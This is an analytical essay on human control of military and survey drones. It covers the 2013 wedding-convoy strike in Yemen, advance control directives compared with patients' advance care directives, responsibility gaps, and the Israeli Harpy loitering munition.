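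On 12 December 2013, two families ate lunch at the home of a bride's parents. Between 50 and 60 people, nearly all of them men, then set out in 11 cars and pickup trucks to take her to the groom's village, 35 kilometres away along a mountain road near the town of Rada'. Abdullah Muhammad al-Tisi, a local sheikh who drove one of the vehicles, said the party could hear a drone overhead and kept celebrating. About halfway, the convoy stopped to wait for a car with a flat tyre, and the sound of the drone grew louder. Three or four men jumped out of the fourth vehicle, a Toyota pickup, and ran.

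At 4:30 p.m. a Hellfire missile hit the pickup. Three more landed close by and sent shrapnel through four other vehicles. The strike killed at least 12 men and wounded at least 15 other people, six of them seriously. The groom's son was among the dead, and shrapnel grazed the bride under one eye. The first press reports ranged from 10 to 17 dead and up to 30 injured, according to The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Airstrike in Yemen worst attack in over a year* (2013).

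Human Rights Watch found that the convoy was a wedding procession. It allowed that members of al-Qaeda in the Arabian Peninsula, the group's branch in Yemen, may have been travelling with it, but concluded that "some, if not all" of the dead and wounded were civilians. It did not find that the strike was unlawful, because that depended on facts about any fighters present that neither government had released. However, it said the strike appeared to fall short of a policy President Obama had announced in May 2013, which required American forces to have near-certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed.

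The United States never formally acknowledged the strike, so its account comes mainly from officials who spoke anonymously. *U.S. drone strike may have killed up to a dozen civilians* (Dozier, 2014) reports what they said. The target, Shawqi al-Badani, escaped. He was an al-Qaeda leader whom the officials linked to a plot that had closed American diplomatic posts that summer. An Air Force general and the National Counterterrorism Center, which combines intelligence from several agencies, each investigated and concluded that no civilians had died. Two officials who had watched the video said the missiles hit three trucks, all carrying armed men.

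The officials also explained why the Pentagon would not publish the details. The military and the CIA both flew drones over Yemen, and the law allowed the government to acknowledge only the military's strikes. If it explained some strikes and stayed silent about others, anyone could work out which ones were the CIA's.

Three months later, the Star Tribune's *Who should control drones?* (2014) reported a dispute inside the American government. Before the attack, the CIA had told the Joint Special Operations Command, the military unit responsible for the strike, that it lacked confidence in the intelligence. Afterwards, CIA analysts thought some of the victims may have been villagers, but the command still maintained that all were militants. According to the article, the National Counterterrorism Center considered the evidence inconclusive, which is hard to reconcile with what Dozier's sources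 said about its investigation.

### What remains disputed

The convoy in Yemen seems to have been a wedding procession, although a congressional aide briefed by the military told the Star Tribune, "This was not a wedding." The relatives' accounts agree with one another, and residents displayed the pieces of the bride's broken wardrobe in Rada'. A former Yemeni official who believed that the strike had targeted al-Qaeda members also had "no doubt" that it hit a wedding convoy.

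It is much less clear who was in the pickup. Relatives said they did not know al-Badani, who came from a city 180 kilometres away. Two Yemeni officials said he was in the truck and got out in time. Some witnesses told the journalist Iona Craig that the passenger was instead a local militant called Nasr al-Hotami. Residents told VICE that the truck was his but that he was not in it when the missile struck. Even if one of these men was there, that would not make the wedding guests around him fighters.

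The Yemeni analyst Abd al-Salam Muhammad gave Human Rights Watch three reasons for thinking that all 12 dead were civilians. The provincial governor and a military commander had apologised for a "mistake" and given the families about $159,000 and 101 assault rifles, a customary gesture of apology. Al-Qaeda had not claimed any of the dead as martyrs, as it often does. And the families had shown the bodies in public, which Muhammad thought they would not have done with known members of the group. None of this is conclusive. For example, armed protesters were blocking the main road to the capital, so the officials had another reason to pay. But Muhammad also found it striking that the central government had not named any of the dead, although it had at first called them terrorists and was usually eager to name the militants it killed. At least some of the 12 were probably civilians.

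The strike had consequences, but secrecy kept the people who decided on it from having to answer for it in public. According to Just Security, the Pentagon stopped its drone operations in Yemen after Yemen asked it to, but the CIA continued its own. In 2021 the families took the United States to the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights over this strike and six later attacks. The Nuhanovic Foundation's *Aziz Al Ameri vs The Government of the United States of America* records that the commission declared the case inadmissible because it lacked jurisdiction over Yemen, and that the families appealed.

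### What the crews saw and what they expected

| | Afghanistan, July 2006 | Yemen, December 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| View from the air | Men in rows near a vehicle, in a cemetery | A halted convoy of 11 vehicles, with armed men in at least three, according to US officials |
| Expectation | Taliban fighters | An al-Qaeda leader |
| Time to watch | "Significant", but the military gave no figure | Unknown, though guests heard a drone during the drive |
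| Written rule | No attack on a cemetery without a waiver | Near-certainty that the target is present and civilians are safe |
| Left to judgment | Whether this was a cemetery, and whether to seek a waiver | Who was in the convoy |

The armed men in the Yemen video are weaker evidence of militancy than they may seem, because men in the tribal areas commonly carry assault rifles and fire them in celebration at weddings. Yemeni weddings are also segregated by sex, so a convoy made up almost entirely of men is normal. A crew looking for militants could easily take both as confirmation. The convoy's size suggested otherwise, since eleven vehicles was far more than al-Qaeda would typically use, as *Deaths in Yemen raise questions on new drone policy*, a New York Times article reprinted in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser, notes.

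The crew may have failed to recognise the wedding, or they may have recognised it and fired anyway because they believed al-Badani was there and the men around him were his fighters. The aide's remark fits the first explanation better, but it is a second-hand account from months later. If the second is correct, the error lay in the intelligence about who was attending the wedding.

The two crews' expectations may have affected them differently. In Afghanistan, the officers expected Taliban and believed they had found them. They could recognise a funeral without doubting this, because Taliban fighters also bury their dead. In Yemen, a crew that saw only a wedding party would have had to question the intelligence that had brought the drone there. The CIA did question it, but whether its warning reached the crew is not publicly known.

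More time might not have helped, because long observation can correct a false belief only if the observers are willing to treat what they see as evidence against it. In Kabul in August 2021, American forces watched a car for about eight hours, according to the U.S. Department of War, and took it for an imminent threat to their troops at the airport. The missile they fired killed ten members of one family. The Intercept's *No Accountability in Military Probe of Kabul Drone Strike* (2021) quotes a critic who says that such incidents are "almost always an intelligence assessment problem" and never a problem with the choice of weapon.

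In Yemen, American forces apparently had time to wait. No official has described an attack so imminent that the strike had to happen during the procession, and Human Rights Watch asked why the forces could not have struck before or after it. The laws of war also require an attacker to do everything feasible to call off a strike once it becomes apparent that the target is not military.

Both operations had a written rule, but the one in Yemen required much more judgment. Once the officers in Afghanistan had recognised a cemetery, they had to follow the rule unless a superior waived it. The Yemen policy required a high degree of certainty about who was present, and the crew and commanders had to judge whether they had reached it. Analysts with access to the same video, intercepted messages and informants' tips later disagreed about who had died. A simple ban on striking wedding processions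 would have left less room for disagreement, but someone would still have had to recognise the wedding.

A person watching a drone's video can therefore recognise something the plan left out, but can also misread it. Two events cannot show how often people do either, especially since one became public through a photograph given to a journalist and the other because people died. Crews must also see many funerals and weddings that nobody reports, so estimates of how reliably people judge such scenes have to come from controlled experiments.

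## Writing the decisions down in advance: directives for machines and for patients

The crews over Afghanistan and Yemen could at least watch a scene before anyone decided whether to fire. On some missions watching does not help, even with a working radio link. For these missions, S. Kate Devitt, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, argues in *Meaningful Human Command* that a commander should sign a document beforehand setting out what the machine may do while it is out of contact. Devitt calls this an advance control directive, modeled on the advance care directive, in which patients record what treatment they would want if they could no longer decide for themselves.

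### Missions that are too fast or too slow to follow

Software that defends a computer network may respond to an attack before a person has understood the first alert. Training can speed up a pilot's reactions, but Devitt argues that it cannot speed up careful reasoning. On a slow mission, such as sending a surveillance vehicle across the deep ocean at a few knots, the operator has almost nothing to do, so their attention drifts and they stop feeling in charge.

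Devitt's remedy is to simulate the operation at a different speed. Before the mission, planners slow a fast operation down until the commander can think about each choice, or speed a slow one up until the choices come often enough to hold a person's attention. Lawyers, engineers, simulation specialists and experienced operators advise. The commander tries many scenarios, sees how each turns out and decides what the machine may do in it.

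The least controversial uses on Devitt's list are robots that search tunnels for trapped miners, torpedoes sent to disable a ship, and defensive cyber operations. The chapter argues that if an autonomous weapon is ever justified, it should have a directive, but it does not argue that any are justified. A village survey is neither very fast nor very slow, but an operator who has to fly it under jamming or radio silence is in the same position as these commanders.

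During the mission, the machine checks its sensor data for differences from the information in the directive, such as the expected weather and terrain. It finds the scenario in the directive that fits the situation and carries out the response authorised for it. It can adjust for changes in its own state, such as an unexpected loss of fuel that shortens its range. It keeps a record and sends it to the commander when contact resumes. The planners use this record to improve the next directive.

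This comparison can go wrong if the situation fits none of the scenarios, or if it seems to fit one but does not. In Devitt's example of the second problem, a sensor reports with 95% confidence that it has detected an enemy truck. The figure describes how well the image fits what the software learned in training, and an enemy could produce the same reading with cardboard cut-outs. Devitt adds that software may never be able to tell reliably when its own readings are untrustworthy. Over the village, a drone might classify a funeral procession as ordinary pedestrians and carry on, with no sign that anything was wrong.

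### A directive for the village survey

Devitt lists nine things that a directive might contain and leaves the details to each country. The list is meant for armed forces, but it suits a survey drone well enough. An operator might fill it in like this:

| Item on Devitt's list | Draft for the village survey |
|---|---|
| Description of the machine | Small multirotor with a downward camera. It can detect people but cannot tell what they are doing. |
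| Operational context | Dry weather and light wind. A village elder has confirmed that no ceremony is planned that morning. |
| Authorised missions and limits | One survey between 9 and 10 a.m., at 60 metres, inside the marked boundary and clear of all places of worship. |
| Legal and governance rules | Aviation permit and privacy law. |
| Commander's goals, values and attitude to risk | The villagers' privacy matters more than a complete map. Gaps in the map are acceptable. |
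| Who is responsible for what | The manufacturer answers for the flight software and the detector. The operator named below answers for the route, the date and the instructions. |
| Safety procedures | Return on low battery. In an emergency landing, keep away from people. |
| Damage and retrieval | The operator collects a fallen drone the same day. |
| Records | Log the position, the camera's state and every change of behaviour. The operator checks all pictures before releasing them. |

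None of these entries tells the drone what to do about a procession that the elder did not know about. The obvious addition is a catch-all clause: "If anything happens that this directive does not cover, stop recording and fly home." A human pilot could follow this instruction, because people notice when something is odd. The drone could not, because it has no way to tell that a line of mourners is something the directive failed to cover. The operator has to replace "anything" with something the drone can detect:

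> If five or more people are within 50 metres of the point below the drone, and no other clause covers them, stop recording and climb to 100 metres. If they are still there after two minutes, fly home by a route that avoids them. Log the reason.

This clause would spare a funeral procession most of the filming, as it would villagers who came out to mourn a national leader, an event no planner could have predicted. The operator has not considered this particular funeral but has decided how to treat people in situations nobody predicted, which closes much of the moral gap.

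The clause still applies only when five people are in the open, so it would not cover a widow alone at a grave. It also assumes that leaving is considerate. If the five people were waving for help beside an overturned bus, the drone would stop filming and return home, even though it had the only pictures of the accident. Devitt raises a similar problem about an autonomous vessel on a secret mission that passes a stranded boat carrying Australian citizens. Helping them might reveal the vessel's position. Devitt holds commanders responsible for what the machine fails to do as well as for what it does, so a rule requiring the drone always to withdraw needs as much justification as any other.

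False alarms are a further problem. On the earlier estimate, about one survey in 150 meets a funeral procession. Suppose the clause triggers on 90% of those flights and 10% of all the others. It would then trigger about 16 times in 150 flights, and only about one trigger in eighteen would involve a funeral. If every trigger ended the survey, the operator would probably soon delete the clause. The draft therefore has the drone first climb and pause recording, which disrupts the survey only slightly, and return home only if the people stay.

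A directive with more clauses would cover more events, and Devitt expects directives to be much more detailed than orders to soldiers, who can interpret a short order for themselves. But the same chapter contains evidence against relying on detailed plans. It quotes the Prussian general Helmuth von Moltke's remark that no plan of operations reaches with any certainty beyond the first meeting with the enemy's main force. It also mentions the battle of Goose Green in the Falklands War, where a detailed, phased plan nearly led the British to disaster. Unlike soldiers, a machine that must follow its directive cannot drop a failing plan.

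### What happened to patients' directives

Advance care directives appeared in the 1970s as a way for patients to avoid unwanted treatment, such as tube feeding, near the end of life. A living will says which treatments to give or withhold. Patients can also appoint a surrogate, usually a relative or friend, to decide for them. Advance care planning is the wider process of discussing these wishes, choosing a surrogate and writing everything down. Researchers have studied it for decades, so they have a lot of evidence about what happens to decisions people make for situations they have only imagined.

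Most of the evidence on advance care planning is discouraging. *Advance Directives/Care Planning* (Morrison, 2020), the editorial on which Devitt relies, refers to 80 systematic reviews covering more than 1,660 studies, which together found only limited, low-quality evidence that planning changed outcomes for patients, families or the health system. Morrison, a palliative care physician, compared the field to his family's 1975 Ford Pinto, a badly designed car that they kept repairing one part at a time.

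*What's Wrong With Advance Care Planning?* (Morrison, Meier and Arnold, 2021) adds five large randomised trials to the evidence, with about 15,000 participants in total. The largest covered 12,479 residents of 360 nursing homes. The others enrolled 1,117 people with cancer, 759 older patients in primary care, 515 people with serious illnesses and 282 with heart failure. None found a meaningful difference between advance care planning and usual care in patients' use of health services, their quality of life, or how well their care matched their goals.

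Montgomery, Hickman and colleagues disputed this verdict. In *Response to Morrison, Advance Directives/Care Planning*, they wrote that they were at least as disappointed in the research as Morrison was, but that his conclusions were faulty. Trials have continued since then, with mixed results.

*Advance Care Planning, End-of-Life Preferences, and Burdensome Care* (Wolff, Scerpella and colleagues, 2024) reports one of the largest trials of such planning, with 64,915 patients aged 65 or over at 51 American primary care practices. Some practices sent patients a blank directive and offered them a conversation with a trained facilitator. Among patients with no recorded wishes at the start, 12.0% had them on file a year later, against 6.6% at the other practices. Among seriously ill patients who died, 28.8% in the planning group received potentially burdensome treatment, such as mechanical ventilation,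 against 20.9% in the comparison group. The researchers had expected planning to reduce such treatment. Only 4.6% of patients in the planning group had the conversation, so it is hard to attribute the increase to the planning itself. The trial also did not measure whether patients had wanted the treatment. Even so, the result does not support the idea that getting more patients to record their wishes reduces burdensome treatment.

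Uptake was also low in a trial in American nursing homes. *Outcomes of a Pragmatic Randomized Clinical Trial of an Advance Care Planning Program* (Hickman, Stump and colleagues, 2025) compared 64 homes whose staff were trained in advance care planning with 64 that continued as usual. The trained staff held planning conversations for only 21% of residents with dementia. The rate of hospital transfers was 9% lower in the homes with trained staff, but the difference could easily have been due to chance.

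Recording patients' wishes is easier. *An Intervention to Increase Advance Care Planning Among Older Adults* (Volandes, Chang and colleagues, 2025) studied 13,800 older people with advanced cancer at 29 clinics. Under the intervention, patients could watch videos about their choices, and clinicians received training in difficult conversations. Staff recorded a discussion of the patient's wishes in 25.3% of cases, compared with 20.8% under usual care. The trial did not test whether the care that followed matched those wishes.

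The most favourable recent result comes from a trial in three emergency departments. Volandes, Bohossian and colleagues (2026), in *Effect of Emergency Department-Initiated Video-Enhanced Advance Care Planning on Documentation*, randomly assigned 598 patients either to usual care or to planning with a video, a conversation and an electronic alert to their doctors. After three months, 45.6% of the planning group had their wishes on record, against 31.3% of the usual-care group. Among the 94 patients who died, the median score for how well care matched their goals was 10 out of 10 with planning and 7 with usual care. Researchers had looked for this kind of benefit in the earlier trials and not found it. But 94 deaths is a small number, and the match between care and goals was not the trial's main measure. The patients were also already in an emergency department when they made their choices,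 so many may have had less to imagine than a healthy person filling in a form at home.

### Why the instructions do not fit later events

Morrison, Meier and Arnold list eight steps that must all succeed. For example, patients have to work out which treatments would suit their goals in situations that have not happened yet, somebody has to record this, and doctors have to read the record and follow it. If each step independently succeeded 90% of the time, all eight would succeed only 43% of the time.

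Imagining the situation is probably the hardest step. I.M. Matters (2012), a magazine for specialists in internal medicine, describes a woman with bile duct cancer who wrote her directive believing that life would not be worth living if she were bedridden. It explains that patients often depart from their directives because they cannot accurately imagine what they will want, or how much they can endure, in a condition they have never experienced. Morrison points out that people adapt to disability, become afraid when death is no longer hypothetical, or want to live long enough to attend a wedding.

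A directive can also state a preference more broadly than the patient means it. *Advance Care Planning (ACP) vs. Advance Serious Illness Preparations and Planning (ASIPP)* describes an older woman who insisted that she "would never want to be on machines". When the interviewer asked whether she would accept them temporarily if she was likely to recover fully, she was no longer certain. She had apparently been thinking of a slow death on a ventilator, just as the survey operator who wrote "avoid sacred buildings" was thinking of buildings. *Exploring older people's end-of-life care preferences over time* (2025) reports evidence that older patients' treatment choices do not always reflect their underlying values. Morrison, Meier and Arnold add that directives are often too prescriptive or too vague to help when a decision is due.

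Having a written directive can discourage people from thinking about the actual situation. During the COVID-19 pandemic, some overwhelmed hospitals followed written directives instead of talking to patients or their surrogates. Penn LDI's *Advance Directives May Inadvertently Harm Advance Care Planning* reports on a 2022 study subtitled "If You Have it In Writing You Don't Have to Worry About It". A drone operator might similarly treat a signed directive as a reason not to watch a flight they could have watched.

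Directives work better for some patients. Morrison's editorial mentions nursing home residents with advanced dementia, and frail older people in New York during the first surge of COVID-19. In *Enough*, Fagerlin and Schneider (2004) argue that living wills generally do not and cannot achieve their purpose, but they can imagine recommending them to patients whose condition is plain and whose crisis is imminent. In these cases, the patient has to predict only a few possible events over a short time. A drone operator can create similar conditions by planning a short flight on the morning it takes place.

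For other patients, many of the critics would rather appoint a person than write more instructions. Time's *The Trouble With Do Not Resuscitate* reports that Fagerlin and Schneider prefer a durable power of attorney, which authorises a relative or trusted friend to decide. Morrison, Meier and Arnold also recommend choosing a surrogate in advance and improving surrogates' conversations with doctors when a real decision comes up. This is the medical equivalent of a handover, though a drone under radio silence has no one to consult. Surrogates have trouble separating the patient's wishes from their own feelings, but they know what has actually happened.

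### How far the comparison holds

Devitt takes this evidence seriously and says anyone who wants to send autonomous machines into a conflict should too. But Devitt replies that "autonomous systems are not human beings and they can be limited". Planners may be able to choose a few functions whose results they can accept, and the machine cannot reconsider the directive or depart from it.

The second part of this reply is convincing, within limits. Many care directives fail because nobody can find them, or because doctors do not read or follow them. A directive loaded into a drone avoids these problems, so it would probably fail less often than the directives in the medical trials. But following instructions reliably only helps if they fit the situation. When a patient's directive does not fit, a doctor or relative at the bedside may notice and object, whereas the drone will carry out its instructions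 anyway.

Limiting what a drone can do reduces the harm it can cause when something unforeseen happens, although it does not limit what can happen beneath it. If the camera switches off whenever people are in view, the drone cannot photograph mourners at a village funeral, even if nobody planning the mission thought of funerals. If the drone is unarmed, it cannot shoot them by mistake. Setting such limits seems the best use of a directive, because it is much easier to list the harms a machine can cause than the events it may meet.

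A more basic difference is that patients make directives about their own bodies, while a commander's directive affects other people, such as the mourners, who never agreed to it. Devitt considers a related objection, that commanders may decide less carefully because they do not risk their own lives, and replies that they still risk legal responsibility and moral injury, the psychological damage of having taken part in something wrong. Those risks give a commander a reason to take care, but they do not provide the consent that gives a patient's directive its authority. A survey operator can at least ask the village beforehand, which a military commander usually cannot do.

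### Who answers for an event that nobody foresaw

Devitt holds commanders morally responsible only if they have autonomy, knowledge and capability. Autonomy means the decision is really theirs. Commanders lack it if someone coerces them, if they follow a computer's advice without thinking, or if their staff show them only the facts that favour signing. Knowledge means they understand, with expert help, what may happen and how likely it is, which is close to anticipatory awareness. Capability means they have the skills this planning requires, such as reasoning about hypothetical cases and probabilities, and knowing what will make the machine stop. Devitt suggests that armies assess these skills in training and again after each operation.

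The chapter also states that people are not morally responsible for an outcome they could not have foreseen. Suppose the survey operator meets all three conditions but has written no catch-all clause, and the drone films villagers who have just heard that their national leader is dead. If the operator could not have foreseen anything like this, it seems that nobody is to blame.

Philosophers call a case like this a responsibility gap if it seems wrong that nobody is responsible. *The Start Button Problem* (Calderonio, 2025) quotes Andreas Matthias, who first described the gap in 2004, on situations in which "nobody has enough control over the machine's actions" to take responsibility for them. In 2007, Robert Sparrow applied the idea to autonomous weapons. When such a weapon kills the wrong person, the commander who activated it did not choose that victim. Sparrow thought blaming the programmers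 would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. The laws of war require that someone can justly be held responsible for deaths in war, so he concluded that armies should not use these weapons.

The village drone does not fit this account well, because Matthias and Sparrow worried about machines whose behaviour their makers cannot predict. The drone follows its planned route exactly, and only the villagers' behaviour was unexpected. A driver who hits a cow that has just broken through a fence may also be blameless, but nobody thinks that cars therefore create a special gap in responsibility. A drone that chose its own response to a crowd would be closer to the case Sparrow had in mind.

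Calderonio replies that even the weapon leaves no such gap, or at least a much smaller one. Calderonio's example is an automatic car factory that does nothing until a person presses a start button. Normally, it builds the car in the blueprint, and the person who pressed the button is responsible for the result. One day a part is missing, so the robots improvise one from other parts and build a car that nobody designed. Calderonio admits that it may be too much to hold the person entirely responsible for this car, but argues that the robots decided nothing, because they were carrying out a program that somebody had started.

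One objection is that people also respond to outside triggers, such as an alarm clock. Calderonio answers that a person can hear the alarm and stay in bed, whereas the factory cannot refuse to start. Another objection is that the person delegates the task to the machine, as an employer might to an employee. Calderonio thinks responsibility passes to an employee along with the task because the employee can refuse it, which a machine cannot do. So Sparrow's commander remains open to blame, because the commander chose to activate the weapon and could foresee that it might make mistakes.

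This shows that somebody has to answer for the result. Whether they deserve blame still depends on whether they took reasonable care, as it did for Ben's flight over the funeral. The argument also doesn't show that the right person to question is the one who pressed the button, who in an army may be a private following orders. Calderonio points out that nothing would have happened if that person hadn't acted, but nothing would have happened without the officer who ordered the mission or the company that built the machine either.

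An advance control directive helps with both problems. It records which commander approved the instructions and what that commander considered. An investigator can then ask whether the simulations were realistic, whether the commander ignored any advice, and whether it was reasonable to launch with those instructions. A catch-all clause makes this questioning stricter. An operator who wrote one knew that the list of scenarios was incomplete, so "I could not have foreseen it" is no longer a full answer. Even if they did not foresee the mourning villagers, they must explain why withdrawal was a sensible response to events missing from the list.

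All this depends on whether the person who signs has thought about the contents. Devitt expects armed forces to build up a library of earlier directives, since the first one for any weapon will take a great deal of work. Reusing them is sensible, but a busy commander could easily sign a long text that other people wrote for a different place. Anyone who saw the signature could then wrongly assume that the commander had the knowledge Devitt requires.

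## A weapon limited by target, place and time: the Harpy

The Harpy is a small Israeli loitering munition, an aircraft that carries an explosive charge and waits in the air for a target. It circles over an area until it picks up an enemy radar signal, then dives into the radar and explodes. It attacks one type of target, in one area, for a limited time, which fits Devitt's suggestion that planners choose a few functions whose results they can accept. It is therefore a good test of whether tight limits can replace a person who watches the mission.

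### From launch to attack

Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI) sells the Harpy for attacks on air defences, which use radar to find and follow aircraft. A radar must transmit to work, and its transmissions reveal its position. *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (Bode and Watts, 2023) describes how the Harpy works. Before launch, its users choose a search area and the frequency bands of the radars they want to destroy. The aircraft flies to the area along a stored route or by satellite coordinates, much as the survey drone follows its waypoints. There it circles and checks incoming radio signals against the chosen bands. If a signal matches, the Harpy homes in on it and attacks without needing anyone's approval.

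If the radar's crew switch it off in time, the Harpy breaks off its attack and goes back to circling. If no radar ever transmits, the Harpy destroys itself when its fuel runs out, according to Weapons Parade, a website about military equipment. This is a weak source for such a detail, but if it is right, the planner also has to consider what is on the ground where the Harpy would destroy itself.

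Users therefore choose a kind of radar and an area, but not the particular radar. Saxon (2016) concludes in *Autonomous Weapon Systems, Human Dignity and International Law* that the last human decision is whether to launch. IAI had disputed this in 2015 emails to Saxon, saying that a person always takes part when its weapons acquire a target. But its own promotional video said that the Harpy operates autonomously and "loiters for many hours", and its brochure *HARPY* (2025) calls the weapon "fully autonomous and independent". Some of the disagreement may be about different versions of the Harpy, because IAI developed a data link in the early 2000s that lets a remote operator pick the target. Bode and Watts say it is unclear whether any army has used the Harpy in its autonomous mode.

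### How long the Harpy can search

According to van Diggelen and colleagues, the Harpy's designers limited its search to two hours to make prediction easier. Most other sources give a much longer time. *Slippery Slope* (Slijper, 2019), a survey of arms makers for the Dutch peace organisation PAX, gives a maximum flight time of nine hours. Bode and Watts found the same figure in IAI's material, and Palladyne AI's sales page, *HARPY Anti-Radiation Loitering Munition*, lists missions of "up to 9 hours".

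IAI also makes two related weapons that carry cameras, the Harop and the Mini Harpy. IAI's own figures for the Mini Harpy's endurance differ. The brochure *Mini HARPY* (2025) gives one hour, while the company's web page gives at least 80 minutes.

| Weapon | How it finds a target | Reported endurance |
|---|---|---|
| Harpy | Radar signals only | 2 hours (van Diggelen and colleagues); 9 hours (Slijper, Bode and Watts, Palladyne AI) |
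| Harop | Radar signals, or an operator using its camera | 6 hours (Slijper); 9 hours (Bode and Watts) |
| Mini Harpy | Radar signals and a camera | 2 hours (Slijper, in 2019); at least 80 minutes or 1 hour (IAI) |

The best-supported endurance figure for the full-sized Harpy is nine hours. This includes the flight to the search area, but flying 200 kilometres, the range that Bode and Watts report, would not take seven hours. The two-hour figure matches early reports of the Mini Harpy, so van Diggelen and colleagues may have confused the two weapons. Their explanation for the limit is also doubtful, because IAI's brochure advertises "extended loitering capability" as an advantage. A commander may be able to order a two-hour search, but the aircraft does not seem to limit searches to two hours.

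### The case for control by narrow limits

The philosopher Wood (2026) defends weapons that nobody can guide or stop after launch. Wood argues that people control such a weapon if they decide beforehand what it may attack and under what conditions, because it then carries out their will. On this view, a definition of meaningful human control that requires live supervision amounts to a ban on autonomous weapons.

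Wood compares the weapon to a smart thermostat that keeps an office comfortable for its owner. The owner wears a thick sweater, so the thermostat cools the room, but the owner has forgotten to allow for a visit from a colleague whose illness makes cold dangerous. The thermostat has no information about the colleague, so it does not respond to the most important moral reason in the situation. Under Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking condition, this would count against the owner's control. Wood replies that the owner controlled the thermostat all along but neglected a duty to the colleague.

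There is also some evidence that decisions made in advance can be better than decisions made on the spot. CNA (2018), an American research centre that studies military operations, reports that misidentification led to about half of the civilian casualties that American forces caused in Afghanistan. In one case, soldiers mistook girls cutting grass with sickles for armed men. From 2009, the international force there did more of the work during planning, for example by studying what normal civilian life in an area looked like. CNA found that these changes reduced civilian casualties without apparent harm to the missions. Soldiers on those missions could still decide not to fire, so the finding supports careful planning but not relying on planning alone.

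Some critics of autonomous weapons accept part of the argument. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) think milder forms of human control may be enough for certain defensive weapons and for others that operate in very limited settings. They object to leaving a weapon without human restraint after launch, especially among civilians. Bode and Watts also want limits on the duration and area of an attack, but they still want a person to assess each target as it appears.

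### The conditions a system is approved for

A self-driving car's operational design domain is the set of conditions in which it is designed to drive itself, such as dry motorways in daylight. A human driver is responsible outside that domain. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021) argue in *Meaningful human control* that such domains focus too much on technical conditions such as road layout and weather. They propose a moral operational design domain that also covers the values and social norms at stake, and they require the system to stay inside it.

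The technical domain of a Harpy mission could be a list of frequency bands, a marked area and a time limit. A moral domain would add that there must be no civilians near any radar in that area. The Harpy can compare a signal with its list and its position with the marked area, but it has no camera and cannot tell whether anyone is standing beside the radar. The person who launches it can therefore only predict that the condition about civilians will be met. If that prediction is wrong, the Harpy will leave its moral domain without changing its behaviour.

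Unforeseen events are easier to handle with Goalkeeper, the naval gun that van Diggelen and colleagues describe. Restricting its automatic mode to open water is a moral condition as well as a technical one, because it helps to keep falling debris away from people. The crew are on board to check that this condition is met, and they can switch the automatic mode off if the ship approaches a harbour. They also have to judge only the ship's present surroundings, whereas the users of a Harpy have to predict events in a distant place for up to nine hours.

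Civilians can be present even over open water, because airliners cross it. CNA lists air defence among the settings where civilians are rare or easy to identify, but *Meaning-less Human Control*, an earlier study by Bode and Watts, examines three airliners that air defences shot down, in 1988, 2014 and 2020. An American warship shot down the first, Iran Air Flight 655, over the Persian Gulf. These cases show that the moral domain for a ship's automatic gun has to include the air traffic above the ship. They are not evidence that automatic guns are worse, because people were operating the weapons in all three.

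### What a longer search does to the risk

A simple model shows how much the length of a search can matter. Let r be the average number of relevant surprises per hour in the search area, such as a family stopping their car beside a radar. Divide a search of T hours into n short intervals. The chance of a surprise in any one interval is about rT/n, so the chance of none in the whole search is about (1 − rT/n)ⁿ. As the intervals get shorter, this approaches exp(−rT). The chance of at least one surprise is therefore:

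> P = 1 − exp(−rT)

At an invented rate of r = 0.05 per hour, or one surprise every 20 hours on average, the chance of at least one surprise is about 10% in two hours and 36% in nine. Over ten separate two-hour searches, the chance of at least one is 63%.

The model assumes that surprises arrive independently and at a constant rate. Neither assumption is very realistic. Roads are busier by day than at night, and one family fleeing a battle is often followed by others. The planner's information also gets older as the search goes on. Suppose instead that the rate is zero at launch, when the information is fresh, and rises by 0.05 per hour every hour. The total expected number of surprises is then 0.05T²/2, which replaces rT in the formula.

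| Length of search | Constant rate of 0.05 per hour | Rate that rises from zero |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 5% | 2% |
| 2 hours | 10% | 10% |
| 9 hours | 36% | 87% |

These numbers are also invented. Both versions give the same risk at two hours but very different risks at nine, which shows why a planner should not judge a nine-hour search by experience with two-hour ones.

Area affects risk in the same way as time. If surprises are equally likely everywhere, doubling the search area doubles r, so a two-hour search of a large area can be as risky as a nine-hour search of a small one. A time limit therefore does little to limit risk unless the area is also limited.

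The formula gives the chance of a surprise, which is higher than the chance of harm. The family may drive on before the Harpy finds the radar, or the Harpy may find its target in the first ten minutes and end the search. To estimate the harm, a planner would also need to know how long surprises last and how often they occur near a target.

In practice, planners rarely know even r. They would need records of many similar searches, but a Harpy has no camera to record who was near the radar, and the explosion destroys the aircraft. A rate measured in one valley or one month of a war may not apply in the next, and an enemy can change it deliberately. Someone also has to decide what counts as a relevant surprise, which is partly a moral question. A planner who counts only deaths will get a lower rate than one who also counts the loss of a village's only clinic.

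### A radar beside civilians

The most serious problem with the argument for narrow limits is that a target description covers only the target, not its surroundings. A military radar on a truck transmits the same signal next to a school as it does in an empty field, so it matches the Harpy's list in both places. A civilian air-traffic radar might also match if it transmitted a similar signal. The Harpy's one relevant fallback, breaking off when the signal stops, depends on the radar's crew and does nothing for people nearby.

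An enemy can exploit this. Van Diggelen and colleagues note in a 2023 chapter that enemies may hide weapons in hospitals and houses of worship because they expect the other side to hold back. A Harpy would attack anyway, so hiding weapons there would endanger civilians without protecting the enemy.

Slijper gives the weight of the Harpy's warhead as 15 kilograms, far less than a large bomb, so people some distance from the radar have a better chance of surviving. The small warhead reduces the harm even if the planner's prediction is wrong, but it does not help people standing beside the radar.

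IAI's brochure for the Mini Harpy implies that a match with the target description is not enough to justify an attack. It lists a "Man in the Loop" as a feature for avoiding collateral damage. According to Janes' *IAI announces new Mini Harpy loitering munition*, the operator can stop an attack at any stage. But this requires a working link to the weapon, and IAI's web page also offers fully autonomous operation as an option.

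Wood could reply that the commander still controlled the Harpy that hit the radar beside the school, as the office owner controlled the thermostat. That reply is good if the commander knew about the school or could easily have found out, because the commander then made a controlled attack and neglected a duty. It is less convincing if a bus full of refugees stopped by the radar an hour after launch, because the commander never had the chance to consider the bus, whereas the office owner had only forgotten about the colleague. Wood's argument identifies a person who must answer for the launch, but it leaves a moral gap because nobody weighed the refugees' lives against the value of destroying the radar.

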